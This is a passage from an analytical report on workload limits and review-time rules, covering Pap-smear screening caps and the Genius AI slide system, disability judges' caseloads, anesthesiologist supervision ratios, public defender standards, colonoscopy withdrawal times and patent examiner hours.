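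The first labels did not explain clearly how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review. Many laboratories counted it once, which worked only if such slides were no more common than in the trial. In the ThinPrep trial they made up 22% of the total. Faison used that share to work out how long the machine-selected fields took. If a screener gets through 200 slides in 480 minutes, and 44 of them also need a full review of 4.8 minutes, then

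200 × t + 44 × 4.8 = 480

where t is the time spent on the fields of one slide. The answer is about 1.35 minutes. The FocalPoint figures, 170 slides with 31% needing full review, give almost the same result. Faison took the agreement as support for the method, although both limits came from the same kind of extrapolation.

In July 2010 the FDA told laboratories to use rounder, more cautious weights and to cap the daily total at 100 units.

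| Type of review | Units | Minutes the weight allows | Faison's estimate of the time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-selected fields only | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.35 |
| Full manual review only | 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Fields, then full manual review | 1.5 | 7.2 | 6.15 |

Suppose a screener looks only at the fields on 100 slides and does both reviews on another 100. The first group uses 50 units and the second 150, for a total of 200, twice the legal limit. At the FDA's allowances, the work would take 16 hours. A laboratory that counted each slide once would have recorded 200 slides and considered the day's workload legal.

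The number of slides allowed now depends on how many need full review. If none does, a screener can read 200. At the ThinPrep trial's rate of 22%, the maximum is 138, and if half need full review it is 100. The weighting is a sensible measure of time, but it gives a screener who is behind on her daily total a reason to decide that a suspicious field looks normal, because calling it suspicious triples the slide's count towards the limit, from 0.5 to 1.5 units. Bredt reported a milder complaint from people who felt that the method penalised screeners for finding abnormalities.

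Fixed weights also ignore differences between screeners. Gutierrez described a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention timing study of 102 screeners. For full manual reviews, the median times fitted the 100-slide limit fairly well, but slower screeners' times could have justified a lower limit. He proposed letting the imaging system calculate each screener's weights from her recent work, within a permitted range. This would suit slow, careful screeners. It could also reward rushing, because faster reviews would lower a screener's weights and so raise her slide allowance, until she reached the bottom of the range.

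### What happened when screeners sped up

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested these limits most directly in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*. They followed three screeners at a laboratory in Indianapolis, who read 9,667 slides over eight weeks. The screeners had 2.5 to 18.5 years of experience, and the laboratory relieved them of all other duties.

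For the first three weeks, the screeners worked at their usual speed. For the next three, they went as fast as they felt was safe. In the last two weeks, the researchers asked each of them to aim for about 15% more than that, stressing that this was an expectation and not a quota. Other screeners re-examined every slide so the researchers could count missed cases.

| Measure | First phase | Last phase |
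|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed cases as a share of abnormal findings | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The screeners found fewer abnormalities and missed more. Missed cases rose from 11 to 21 (last row), but the P-value is .08, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. The researchers also tripled the missed cases in both phases, assuming that rescreening had caught only 30% of all missed cases, and obtained a P-value below .01. This doesn't strengthen the result, because multiplying the counts makes the sample look larger without adding any observations.

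The figures for abnormal findings are also inconsistent. The paper gives 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107 for the last phase, which is 9.7%, not 8.3%. Its separate counts for the three screeners add up to 267, or 8.6%. A fall from 10.4% to 8.6% would be statistically significant (P about .02), but a fall to 9.7% could easily be due to chance. Neither count supports the paper's reported P-value of below .001.

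The study also had only three participants and no control group reading at a steady pace over the same weeks. The slides in the last phase came from different women, who may have had fewer abnormalities. The screeners knew that colleagues would recheck everything, which may have made them less careful, and they had little time to get used to the faster pace.

The three screeners' accounts afterwards make the numbers more believable. They had turned the expectation into a personal quota, and two used a timer. They normally glanced outside the 22 fields but stopped doing so, and they ignored subtle changes that would usually have led them to examine the whole slide. They also stopped showing difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. All three felt they could not work like this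 routinely.

Laboratories often test borderline smears for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. The share of borderline findings that tested positive rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. This also fits the account, since the share would be expected to rise if screeners had stopped flagging less obvious cases.

The average workload in the last phase was also roughly within the federal limit. Elsheikh and colleagues counted each slide as one, but with the FDA's later weights, the average day comes to about 66 units in the first phase and 83 in the last. The screeners spent 6.7 hours a day on slides in the last phase, for which the limit is about 84 units. The fastest of the three would have gone slightly over hers.

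Professional societies concluded that the limit was too high. In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology advised laboratories using imaging systems to keep their average at or below 70 units a day. Elsheikh (2015) lists the evidence for this advice, including a second study of three screeners, using the FocalPoint system, that had similar results. A review of earlier studies also found that the ThinPrep system improved detection of high-grade lesions, the abnormalities most likely to become cancer, at workloads of 60 to 103 slides a day but not above. Elsheikh co-wrote all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

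The society also recommended no more than seven hours of Pap screening a day, and a full manual review of at least 15% of slides or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings, whichever is higher. The minimum for full reviews addresses the shortcut that the Indianapolis screeners took. It is a useful addition to a cap because it limits how far people can meet their numbers by accepting what the machine shows them. A screener could still satisfy it by choosing easy slides for full review.

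### The Genius AI system

The newest device, the Genius system, does more than select places to look under a microscope. It makes a digital image of the entire slide, and a neural network picks out cells and groups them by the kind of abnormality they may show. The screener sees five rows of six images, and can open six more per row or move around the whole slide on screen. She must look at the entire gallery before deciding, and should go back to the glass slide if she is uncertain.

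Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the manufacturer's label, describes a trial with 1,994 slides at four laboratories. Teams of one screener and one pathologist read each slide three times, first by ordinary microscopy, then with the older ThinPrep imager and finally with Genius, with at least two weeks between readings. A separate panel supplied the reference diagnosis. With Genius, the teams correctly identified 81.5% of slides with high-grade lesions or cancer, compared with 74.0% by ordinary microscopy. They also wrongly flagged 5.2% of the other slides at that level, up from 2.8%. Results varied by site, and at one laboratory the teams' detection of abnormalities of any grade fell from 93.2% to 87.7%.

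Hologic also timed the 12 screeners, whose median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. Differences in speed accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in sensitivity, the share of abnormal slides a screener flags. The fastest screener flagged 92.3% of abnormal slides and cleared 93.8% of normal ones. The slowest flagged 98.0% of abnormal slides but cleared only 72.6% of normal ones. The screener with the lowest sensitivity, 81.3%, took a median of 116 seconds per case, longer than most.

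This doesn't necessarily contradict the Indianapolis study, in which Elsheikh and colleagues pushed the same people to work faster. Hologic compared people who worked at speeds they chose, and a fast reader may simply be a skilled one. Both the screener who does well at 46 seconds and the one who takes 148 might do worse if pushed to work faster. Twelve people are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship between speed and accuracy.

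The trial also used an unusually high share of abnormal slides, which Hologic deliberately included to have enough to measure detection. They made up about 36% of the slides suitable for diagnosis, roughly five times the share in the ThinPrep trial. A screener who finds something on every third slide may have more reason to keep looking than one who has just seen thirty normal slides in a row. Birdsong warned that people may become worse at detecting disease as it becomes rarer, and expected HPV vaccination to make it rarer.

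The trial also did not test a full day's work. Screeners did not work on it full time, so their results are weak evidence of how they would perform in the last hour of a long shift. Yet the label allows up to 200 Genius cases in eight hours, an average of 144 seconds each. FDA's decision summary, *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, relies on the same timing data and sets the same limit. Each Genius case counts as 0.5 unit, a full review of a glass slide as 1, and both together as 1.5. A screener who reads 180 cases on screen only and another six both on screen and on glass has used 99 units.

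The AI system therefore has the same weight that the FDA had given to 22 fields under a microscope. That weight may be about right, since 11 of the 12 screeners had a median below 144 seconds per case, which is the average time available when 200 cases are spread over eight hours. However, a few long cases can push an average well above the median. At her median speed, the fastest screener could review 200 cases in under three hours. The prorating rule would require her to spread them over eight hours, and an inspector would have to rely on the time records to know whether she had.

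Unlike with the older imager, a screener who becomes suspicious and searches the whole slide on screen still uses only 0.5 unit, because the extra unit applies only to a review of the glass. The search takes more of her time but no more of her allowance, so the count no longer shows whether a screener searches every slide or never looks past the gallery.

*The Future of Lab Compliance* (Lippiello and Maitland, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the federal agencies responsible for CLIA asked for comments on whether to update it, including on how laboratories use and monitor AI when they interpret slides. The request does not change any current requirement. Earlier that year, regulators ended their leniency towards screeners who reviewed digital slides away from the laboratory, according to the College of American Pathologists' *CMS issues new CLIA guidance for labs*.

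### New York's lower limit

States can set stricter limits than the federal one, and New York has done so for decades. Its basic limit is 80 Pap slides in 24 hours, or 100 slides in total if the rest come from other parts of the body. New York also requires laboratories to reassess each screener's limit, normally every six months but every three months during the screener's first year using a semi-automated device.

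A laboratory director can let an experienced screener who reads only Pap slides examine up to 96 a day. The director must base that decision on the screener's accuracy and skills test results, and must notify the state. The number came from the statute. Justia's *Clinical Laboratories and Cytotechnologists Examining Pap Smears* (2022) reproduces its earlier form, which set the standard at 80 slides a day and let regulators raise it by at most 20%. That version also required screeners with several jobs to tell each laboratory how much work they had already done that day, and capped the civil penalty for a screener who broke the limit at $500.

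The legislature removed the 80-slide limit from state law in December 2024. The current law, *Clinical laboratories and cytotechnologists examining Pap smears* (New York State Senate, 2024), requires only that the state's workload rules be at least as strict as the federal ones. The health department kept the lower limit in its own standards, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the exception for 96 slides (New York State Department of Health, *Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026).

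The same document appears to raise the basic limit from 80 Pap slides to 100. If so, nobody would need an exception to read 96, and that deletion may not make the rule stricter overall. Under the current rule, a director has to justify anything above 80 with evidence about the particular screener. If the limit rises to 100, the director will instead need a reason to set a lower one, and Bredt's estimate suggests that few directors will set one. The state accepted comments until 4 September, according to the Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards*.

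## Caseload limits on disability judges, anesthesiologists and public defenders

US authorities have limited how many claims a Social Security judge receives, how many operations an anesthesiologist directs at once and how many clients a public defender takes on. Disability claims, operations and criminal cases vary far more than Pap slides, which are similar enough that a single numerical limit can work for everyone who reads them.

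### A target and a ceiling for disability judges

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose health prevents them from working. If a state office refuses a claim, the claimant can eventually ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but decides cases independently. After the hearing, the judge usually gives a staff writer the outcome and the reasons for it. The writer drafts the decision, and the judge edits and signs it. The sign-off is nominal if the judge hasn't read enough of the medical file to know whether the draft is right.

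In 2007, facing a large backlog, Social Security's chief judge asked every full-time disability judge to issue 500 to 700 dispositions (decisions plus dismissals) a year. That allows roughly three to four hours per case in a 2,080-hour working year. GAO, Congress's audit office, found no record of how the agency chose the numbers (*Social Security Disability*, 2021). Fewer than half of all judges had reached 500 in any of the three years before the request.

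Some judges worked much faster. *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2012) reported that the busiest judge issued 3,620 dispositions in fiscal 2010, or one every 34 minutes in a 2,080-hour year. In 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* profiled another judge, who approved nearly every claim and took a disproportionate number of cases from one lawyer.

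The agency then capped the number of new cases that managers could assign to each judge. The first three ceilings come from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014), and the last comes from its *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report* (2017).

| Year | Most new cases per judge |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2012 | 1,200 |
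| Fiscal 2013 | 960 |
| Fiscal 2014 | 840 |
| 2015 | 760 |

A caseload cap on disability judges is easy to enforce because managers control the supply of cases and can stop sending them. But the first cap restricted very few judges. Before it took effect, only eight of 1,398 judges issued more than 1,200 dispositions in fiscal 2010, and only four did in 2011.

### What changed after the ceilings

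By fiscal 2023 the highest total for any judge was 609 and the average was 301, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). The number of judges who approved more than 70% of claims had fallen by two-thirds since 2010.

The ceilings can explain little of the 609 figure, because none applied that year. The agency had also suspended its minimum of 500. It normally applies both limits only when enough people are waiting for hearings to keep the judges busy.

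The fall in approvals has several other possible causes. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023), in *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment*, studied decisions from 2007 to 2015, when the approval rate at hearings fell by 22 percentage points. They attribute 28% to 36% of the fall, or six to eight points, to new training, reviews of unusual judges and software that showed judges how their decisions compared with others'. Changes in the mix of claims and in the job market explained little of the fall. They didn't measure the effect of the ceilings.

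The economy probably mattered more for the number of new awards, which also depends on how many people apply. Liu and Quinby (2023), in *Why Did Disability Insurance Rolls Drop from 2015 to 2019?*, attribute about half of the decline in the rate of new awards to a strong economy and half to stricter appeals.

The best evidence linking volume to quality comes from 44 judges who issued at least 700 dispositions and approved at least 85% of claims in each of two or more years between 2007 and 2013. Agency reviewers checked a random sample of approvals from fiscal 2011 and sent back 32% of those by the 44 judges, compared with 17% for judges overall. The number of judges who met both criteria fell from 32 in 2009 to seven in 2013. However, the decline began before the first ceiling, and limiting assignments makes it harder to reach 700 dispositions whether or not judges read more carefully.

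The SSA Office of the Inspector General also estimated that the 44 judges had wrongly approved about 24,900 claims, at a cost of $2 billion. This figure is less solid than it looks, because the agency's reviewers would have reversed only five of the 275 approvals sampled outright. They would have returned another 108 for a new decision, and past experience suggested that about 29 of those would end in a denial or dismissal. The inspector general added four more for files with missing records, for a total of 38, and applied that rate to all 180,000 approvals.

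### Reviews triggered by unusual patterns

Since 2011 the agency has also conducted "focused reviews" of individual judges. A monitoring system looks for combinations of warning signs, such as a very high number of dispositions, many approvals without a hearing or frequent cases with the same representative. An extreme approval rate alone doesn't trigger a review. Reviewers read a sample of the judge's finished cases, usually 60 to 90 in the early years, after the period for changing a decision has passed. The review can therefore lead to training or discipline but can't correct the cases in the sample.

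One judge's approval rate fell from 96% to 76% after two focused reviews and compulsory training. Most of that drop may have happened anyway, because the national average fell from 67% to 55% over the same period. The gap between the judge's rate and the average narrowed from 29 points to 21.

The group results are similarly modest. Of the 24 judges with the most extreme approval rates in 2010, the agency had reviewed ten by 2017. Seven of those ten had left the agency or moved out of the extreme group, but so had nine of the 14 it had not reviewed. People with extreme results in one year tend to be closer to average later, and many of these judges were near retirement.

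It is also unclear how many of the judges with extreme approval rates were making mistakes. The inspector general concluded in a 2025 report that a high or low rate does not by itself show error. The agency's Appeals Council had agreed with more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed from most of the 24 most extreme judges in fiscal 2023. The people interviewed attributed the differences to how judges interpret evidence, how much medical evidence claimants have and what kind of work is common locally.

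That conclusion is correct but limited, because the Appeals Council's agreement is a weak test of generous judges. People who win their cases have little reason to appeal. Focused reviews of 12 of the 24 judges also found problems such as findings without enough evidence. One office had a judge who approved 91% of claims and another who approved 21%. Offices assign cases by rotation, so the two probably saw similar claimants. Unless the legal standard is loose enough to allow both rates, at least one of them was often wrong, though the percentages don't show which.

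### Four operations per anesthesiologist

In many American hospitals, a nurse anesthetist or a trainee stays with the patient throughout an operation while an anesthesiologist oversees several operating rooms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays the anesthesiologist for "medical direction" of up to four cases at once. In each case the doctor must:

- examine the patient beforehand and prescribe the anesthesia plan
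- take part personally in the most demanding stages, including going under and waking up where applicable
- make sure a qualified person does everything else
- check on the patient at frequent intervals
- stay physically available for emergencies
- provide any care needed afterwards.

The doctor must also document the examination, the aftercare and their presence at the demanding stages.

This design is more careful than a headcount, because a doctor who directs four cases but skips the duties has not met the conditions for payment. The anesthesiologist normally receives half the usual fee for each case with a nurse anesthetist, so four cases bring in as much as two done alone. Medicare doesn't forbid a fifth case, but beyond four it pays a much smaller amount per case.

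Even within the limit, an anesthesiologist's duties can be impossible to perform. *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions of Anesthetics* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) used a hospital's records to work out when two patients would need the same anesthesiologist at once. Such conflicts would have occurred on 35% of days with two rooms per anesthesiologist and on 99% with three. A hospital can avoid them by staggering the start of operations or keeping a spare anesthesiologist free, but both cost money.

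Vague duties are also hard to enforce. In *Donegan v. Anesthesia Associates of Kansas City* (2016), a whistleblower accused a practice of billing for medical direction when its doctors weren't in the operating room as patients woke. A federal appeals court ruled for the practice because Medicare had not defined when waking up ends, and the practice could reasonably believe that seeing patients in the recovery room was enough.

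*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, which Burns, Saager and colleagues published in *JAMA Surgery* in 2022, is the largest study of patient harm. They used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations the anesthesiologist was covering during each patient's surgery. They then matched patients on health, type of surgery and hospital, leaving 578,815 adults who had major surgery at 23 hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of serious complication.

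| Average number of overlapping operations | Patients who died or had a serious complication |
|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

If the difference between the top and bottom rows is causal, covering three to four operations instead of one to two harms about one extra patient in every 145. All of these caseloads were within Medicare's limit of four, so the results suggest that risk rises gradually, with no threshold at four.

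The causal claim is open to dispute because hospitals don't assign doctors to rooms at random. An anesthesiologist may cover four rooms on days when surgeons and ward nurses are also overstretched, and matching can't remove differences that the records don't capture. But hospitals may also give the sickest patients to doctors with fewer rooms, which would make the study understate the risk. The professions also have opposing interests in the question. Anesthesiologists gain work from lower ratios, while the nurse anesthetists' association argues that its members don't need a doctor's direction.

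### Hours per case for public defenders

About nine in ten American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas. By signing a plea form, the defence lawyer tells the judge that they have looked into the case and advised the client. But an overloaded public defender may meet a client for the first time in the courthouse corridor and recommend the prosecutor's offer minutes later.

The best-known limit dates from 1973, when a national commission recommended at most 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours per lawyer per year. In a 2,080-hour year, this allows about 14 hours per felony, whether it is a car theft or a murder.

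Pace, Brink and colleagues proposed a replacement in the *National Public Defense Workload Study* (2023). They asked 33 experienced criminal defence lawyers to estimate the time a lawyer needs for each type of case, then to discuss and revise their estimates.

| Type of case | Hours needed | Cases per year at 2,080 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Felony that can lead to life without parole | 286 | 7 |
| Murder | 248 | 8 |
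| Mid-level felony | 57 | 36 |
| Low-level felony | 35 | 59 |
| Low-level misdemeanour | 13.8 | 150 |

Setting separate figures for each type of case fixes the worst fault of the 1973 standard, but the figures are based on defence lawyers' opinions of what good work requires. The panel didn't test whether clients fare better when their lawyer has 59 cases rather than 90, and its members had a professional interest in lower caseloads. Evidence from court outcomes would be more persuasive, but little of it seems to separate the effect of caseload from the effects of pay, experience and support staff.

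Washington State has turned the new figures into binding rules. In June 2025 its Supreme Court set annual limits of 47 felony credits or 120 misdemeanour credits per lawyer, starting in January 2026. A low-level felony counts as one credit and more serious felonies count for more. The old felony limit was 150 cases. At 35 hours per credit, 47 credits come to 1,645 hours, which leaves time for training, leave and administration. Lawyers must also certify their own compliance to the courts.

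The state bar wanted the full reduction by 2027, but the court gave local governments up to ten years after cities and counties warned that they couldn't afford or find enough lawyers. Cities and counties pay for most public defence in the state. A county with 3,000 low-level felonies a year, for example, needs 20 lawyers if each takes 150 cases, but 64 if each takes 47. If it can hire only 40, they can take 1,880 cases at the lower limit, which leaves 1,120 defendants without a lawyer.

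In 2021 Oregon moved away from contracts that paid by the case and instead capped the number of cases per lawyer. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order to release people from jail if they had gone seven days without a lawyer, and by 2025 several thousand defendants were waiting for one. Some prosecutors blamed the caps, while defenders blamed low pay and years of understaffing. Both explanations are probably right, since a cap exposes a shortage that lawyers had been covering by taking too many cases.

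### Queues, substitutes and targets

A cap protects some people from a rushed review by making others wait, which can do serious harm. GAO found that about 1.2% of people appealing a disability refusal between 2008 and 2019 died before a final decision. The queue grew while the caps on judges' caseloads fell. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Factors Related to Decreased Administrative Law Judge Productivity* (2017), pending cases rose from 705,367 in fiscal 2011 to over 1.1 million in 2016, and the average wait rose from 426 to 543 days.

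The ceilings were probably a minor cause. The inspector general blamed a shortage of support staff, longer medical files, closer attention to quality and the extra time that denials take. An earlier report from the same office linked the ceilings to a fall in the share of judges reaching 500 dispositions, from 59% to 26%, but judges could still decide 500 cases under a limit of 760 new ones. The agency hired almost 700 decision writers in 2018 and 2019, and 81% of full-time judges reached 500 dispositions in 2019.

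Employers can also shorten a queue by giving work to people the cap doesn't cover. Medicare pays the full fee for a nurse anesthetist working without medical direction, so a hospital that can't meet the four-case rule may be able to bill that way without losing money. In 2007, the SSA gave senior attorneys the power to approve claims without a hearing, but they had to pass any claim they didn't approve to a judge. They approved about 45,000 claims in 2010, and Hoynes and colleagues report that some administrators thought the programme had raised the overall approval rate. The programme predates the ceilings on judges' caseloads, so they didn't cause it, but it illustrates the risk of moving work to staff who can approve claims but not refuse them.

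A limit is also likely to become a target when the same organisation sets both the limit and the target. The SSA calls its range of 500 to 700 an expectation, not a quota. But by 2017 judges who wanted to work from home had to schedule an average of 50 hearings a month, and 47 of the 54 judges GAO surveyed said the annual expectation was too high. BenefitsPRO's *Judges sue Social Security over case quotas* (2013) reported that the judges' union had filed a lawsuit alleging that some members, to keep up, approved claims they might otherwise have denied. An appeals court later held that federal employment law barred the suit.

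The union's claim is plausible because the agency estimated that an approval takes about four hours to draft and a denial about eight. Of the 12 judges with the highest approval rates each year, nine decided more cases than their office colleagues' average in 2010, eight did in 2016, and three did in 2023, when no minimum applied. Twelve judges a year is a tiny sample and much else had changed, but this is the pattern one would expect if the target had encouraged quick approvals.

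Budgets can have the same effect without pressure from a manager. If a county pays for one public defender per 150 felonies because 150 is the legal maximum, every lawyer will carry 150, including those with the hardest cases. A rule against treating the limit as a target may not help much, since laboratories that screen Pap smears have such a rule and most screeners' personal limits reportedly still equal the legal maximum.

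## Minimum review times and time logs

A volume cap limits how many files a person may take on, but that person can still rush through each one. Regulators can also set a minimum review time for each item, require a time log that inspectors may ask to see, or add up how long someone's recorded work should have taken and look for totals that exceed a day. The federal Pap test rules limit both slides and hours, and require a log of both to enforce those limits.

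A minimum review time also caps the number of reviews a person can do in a working day. It is stricter than an ordinary cap because the reviewer can't hurry through easy files to save time for hard ones. The best evidence on whether people use the required minutes to look more carefully comes from colonoscopy.

### Minimum times in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. The main aim is to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. If the doctor finds nothing, nobody usually looks again for years, so a rushed examination rarely comes to light.

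Barclay and colleagues (2006), in *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy*, timed 12 experienced doctors in one Illinois practice. When the doctors removed no growths, their average times for withdrawing the colonoscope ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Experts considered six minutes the minimum for an adequate examination. Doctors who averaged six minutes or more found growths in 28.3% of the patients they screened, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors.

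The practice then set a minimum of eight minutes, or two minutes for each segment of the bowel, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Barclay's group reported in *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008) that the share of patients found to have growths rose from 23.5% to 34.7%. The doctors had also adopted specific inspection techniques, and the study had no comparison group, so the longer time may not explain the whole increase.

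A larger institution tried a minimum time with much less success. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (Sawhney and colleagues, 2008) followed 42 doctors whose institution had asked them to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the colonoscope. Over nearly 24,000 colonoscopies, compliance in examinations where doctors removed nothing rose from 65% to almost 100%. Doctors found 0.48 polyps per examination at the start, and this number did not increase for polyps of any size.

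Measuring time without setting a minimum has had mixed results. At one hospital, doctors found polyps in 37.7% of colonoscopy patients in the five months before the hospital began recording withdrawal times and 41.2% in the five months after, a difference that could be due to chance (*Effect of simply recording colonoscopy withdrawal time*, 2010). Screening examinations that found nothing averaged 11 minutes once recording began, so these doctors may have had little need to slow down.

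*Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate* (Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues, 2016) reports on seven doctors at a Swiss hospital, whom nurses timed secretly for four and a half months and then openly for as long again. In examinations without removals, the median withdrawal time rose from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes, and the share under six minutes fell from 85% to 13%. The share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas rose from 21.4% to 36.0%. The two groups of patients may have differed, and doctors who know they are being watched may improve in ways other than slowing down. The secret phase is still useful as a record of what doctors did when they thought nobody was checking.

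Randomised trials provide firmer evidence that time matters. In *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate*, Zhao and colleagues (2022) assigned 1,027 patients to colonoscope withdrawals of six or nine minutes and used a timer to adjust the doctors' speed. Doctors found adenomas in 27.1% of the six-minute group and 36.6% of the nine-minute group. The gain was largest for less experienced doctors, whose rate rose from 23.5% to 36.8%. In *9-Minute Withdrawal Time Improves Adenoma Detection Rate Compared With 6-Minute Withdrawal Time*, Aziz, Haghbin and colleagues (2023) pooled three trials and found that the longer time raised the detection rate by 23%, with a confidence interval of 9% to 40%.

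Very short examinations perform even worse. In a trial of 200 patients summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, four highly skilled doctors withdrew the camera in either three or six minutes, then inspected every patient again for six minutes. The first inspection missed 48% of adenomas when it took three minutes and 23% when it took six. *A prospective study evaluating an artificial intelligence-based system for withdrawal time measurement* reports that American guidance has since raised the recommended withdrawal time from six minutes to eight.

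### Why a correlation may not survive a mandate

Barclay's slower doctors may have found more because they were more careful. A careful doctor looks behind folds and goes back over areas that were hard to see, which takes time. If care explains both the longer examinations and the extra findings, a rule that requires only a minimum time may not ensure the care that produced those findings.

Suppose a careful doctor takes eight minutes to inspect the bowel and finds adenomas in 35% of patients, while a hurried one takes four minutes and finds them in 20%. Under an eight-minute minimum, the hurried doctor could comply by using the extra time to look behind folds, and her rate might approach 35%. She could also comply by inspecting as before and leaving the camera in place for another four minutes, and her rate would stay at 20%.

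Finding a growth also lengthens the examination, because the doctor stops to examine it and usually removes it, so the correlation in routine records is hard to interpret. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, a study of 31,780 colonoscopies, predicts detection rates of 13.6% at six minutes, 21.0% at eight and 28.2% at ten. The rate at nine minutes would be roughly 25%, about 80% higher than at six. In the pooled trials, which assigned the longer examination at random, the gain was only 23%. The patients differed, but the gap suggests that much of the correlation isn't caused by the extra time.

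The trials show that extra minutes can help, so Sawhney's null result still needs explaining. The policy may have added too little time. If each of the 35% of examinations that had fallen short became two minutes longer, the average would rise by 0.7 minutes. In Zhao's trial, three extra minutes produced about 0.2 more polyps per patient, so 0.7 minutes might produce 0.05 more, raising Sawhney's figure from 0.48 to about 0.53. But an increase like that would probably have been visible in a study of that size.

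A likelier explanation is how the doctors used the time. In Sawhney's study, as Vavricka and colleagues describe it, a nurse recorded the withdrawal time at the end of the procedure and doctors received reports on their compliance. A doctor could therefore comply by waiting at the end. Zhao's timer regulated speed during the examination, and Barclay's group divided its eight minutes among the segments of the bowel. None of these studies directly compared a minimum total time with a steady pace.

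Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested pace more directly in *Effect of an artificial intelligence-based quality improvement system*. Their software estimated the camera's speed by comparing successive video frames and showed it on a dial that turned red when the doctor went too fast. They randomly assigned 1,076 patients at a hospital in Wuhan to an ordinary examination or to one with the dial, a separate AI system that marked possible polyps on the screen, or both.

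| Help given to the doctor | Patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| None | 14.8% |
| AI that marks possible polyps | 21.3% |
| Speed dial | 24.5% |
| Both | 30.6% |

Doctors with the dial did at least as well as those with the polyp detector, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding the dial significantly improved the results of doctors who already had the detector. The doctors knew which aids they had, so those with the dial may also have tried harder.

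A single minimum also suits some doctors better than others. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, strong performers can achieve high detection rates quickly, while weak ones need 11 to 14 minutes. A six-minute rule can therefore slow down a strong doctor and still give a weaker one too little time.

### What happens when an employer cuts the time

The US Patent Office provides evidence on what happens when reviewers get less time. Its examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, deciding whether the invention is new enough to deserve a patent. The office sets the hours an examiner should need and cuts them by 10% to 15% at each promotion because it assumes senior staff work faster.

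In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. The table gives the hours allowed in a simple field and a complex one. The last column shows how much more often examiners granted patents than they had at the lowest grade, after adjusting for years of experience.

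| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Change in grant rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, some power to sign alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +8.4 |
| GS-14, full power to sign alone | 10.2 | 23.4 | +10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of applications overall, so a ten-point change is large. Without the adjustment for experience, the increase from the lowest grade to the highest was 18.6 points.

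The study compares each examiner with the same person at other grades, so it doesn't matter if lenient examiners are more likely to win promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners are unlikely to receive better inventions. Examiners also reach each grade after different numbers of years, which let the researchers separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. Grant rates jumped at promotion and did not keep climbing afterwards. Examiners who had spent nine years or more at the top grade had grant rates more than five percentage points lower than when they first reached it.

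Promotion can still change more than the time examiners have. At the last two steps in the table, they gain the power to sign some or all decisions without a senior colleague's review, which may make them less careful. But review evidently did not prevent grant rates from rising at earlier steps. By the ordinary GS-13 grade, where examiners had 39% less time than at GS-7 and a senior examiner still had to review their decisions, grant rates had already risen by 6.6 points.

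The law presumes that an invention deserves a patent unless the examiner gives reasons why not, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding the earlier invention that would defeat an application has to grant it. Frakes and Wasserman found that promoted examiners contributed a smaller share of the earlier work cited in patents and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. The patents they granted were also less likely to be approved in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. This suggests that some of the extra patents were mistakes, although foreign offices can be wrong too.

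Reviewers of finished drafts often face the same imbalance, because signing takes a moment and rejecting usually requires an explanation. The patent examiners seem to have needed the hours they lost, though Sawhney's doctors may not have used all the time they had. A rule that protects review time from an employer's cuts may therefore be more useful than one that makes an unwilling reviewer slow down.

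### Adding up impossible weeks

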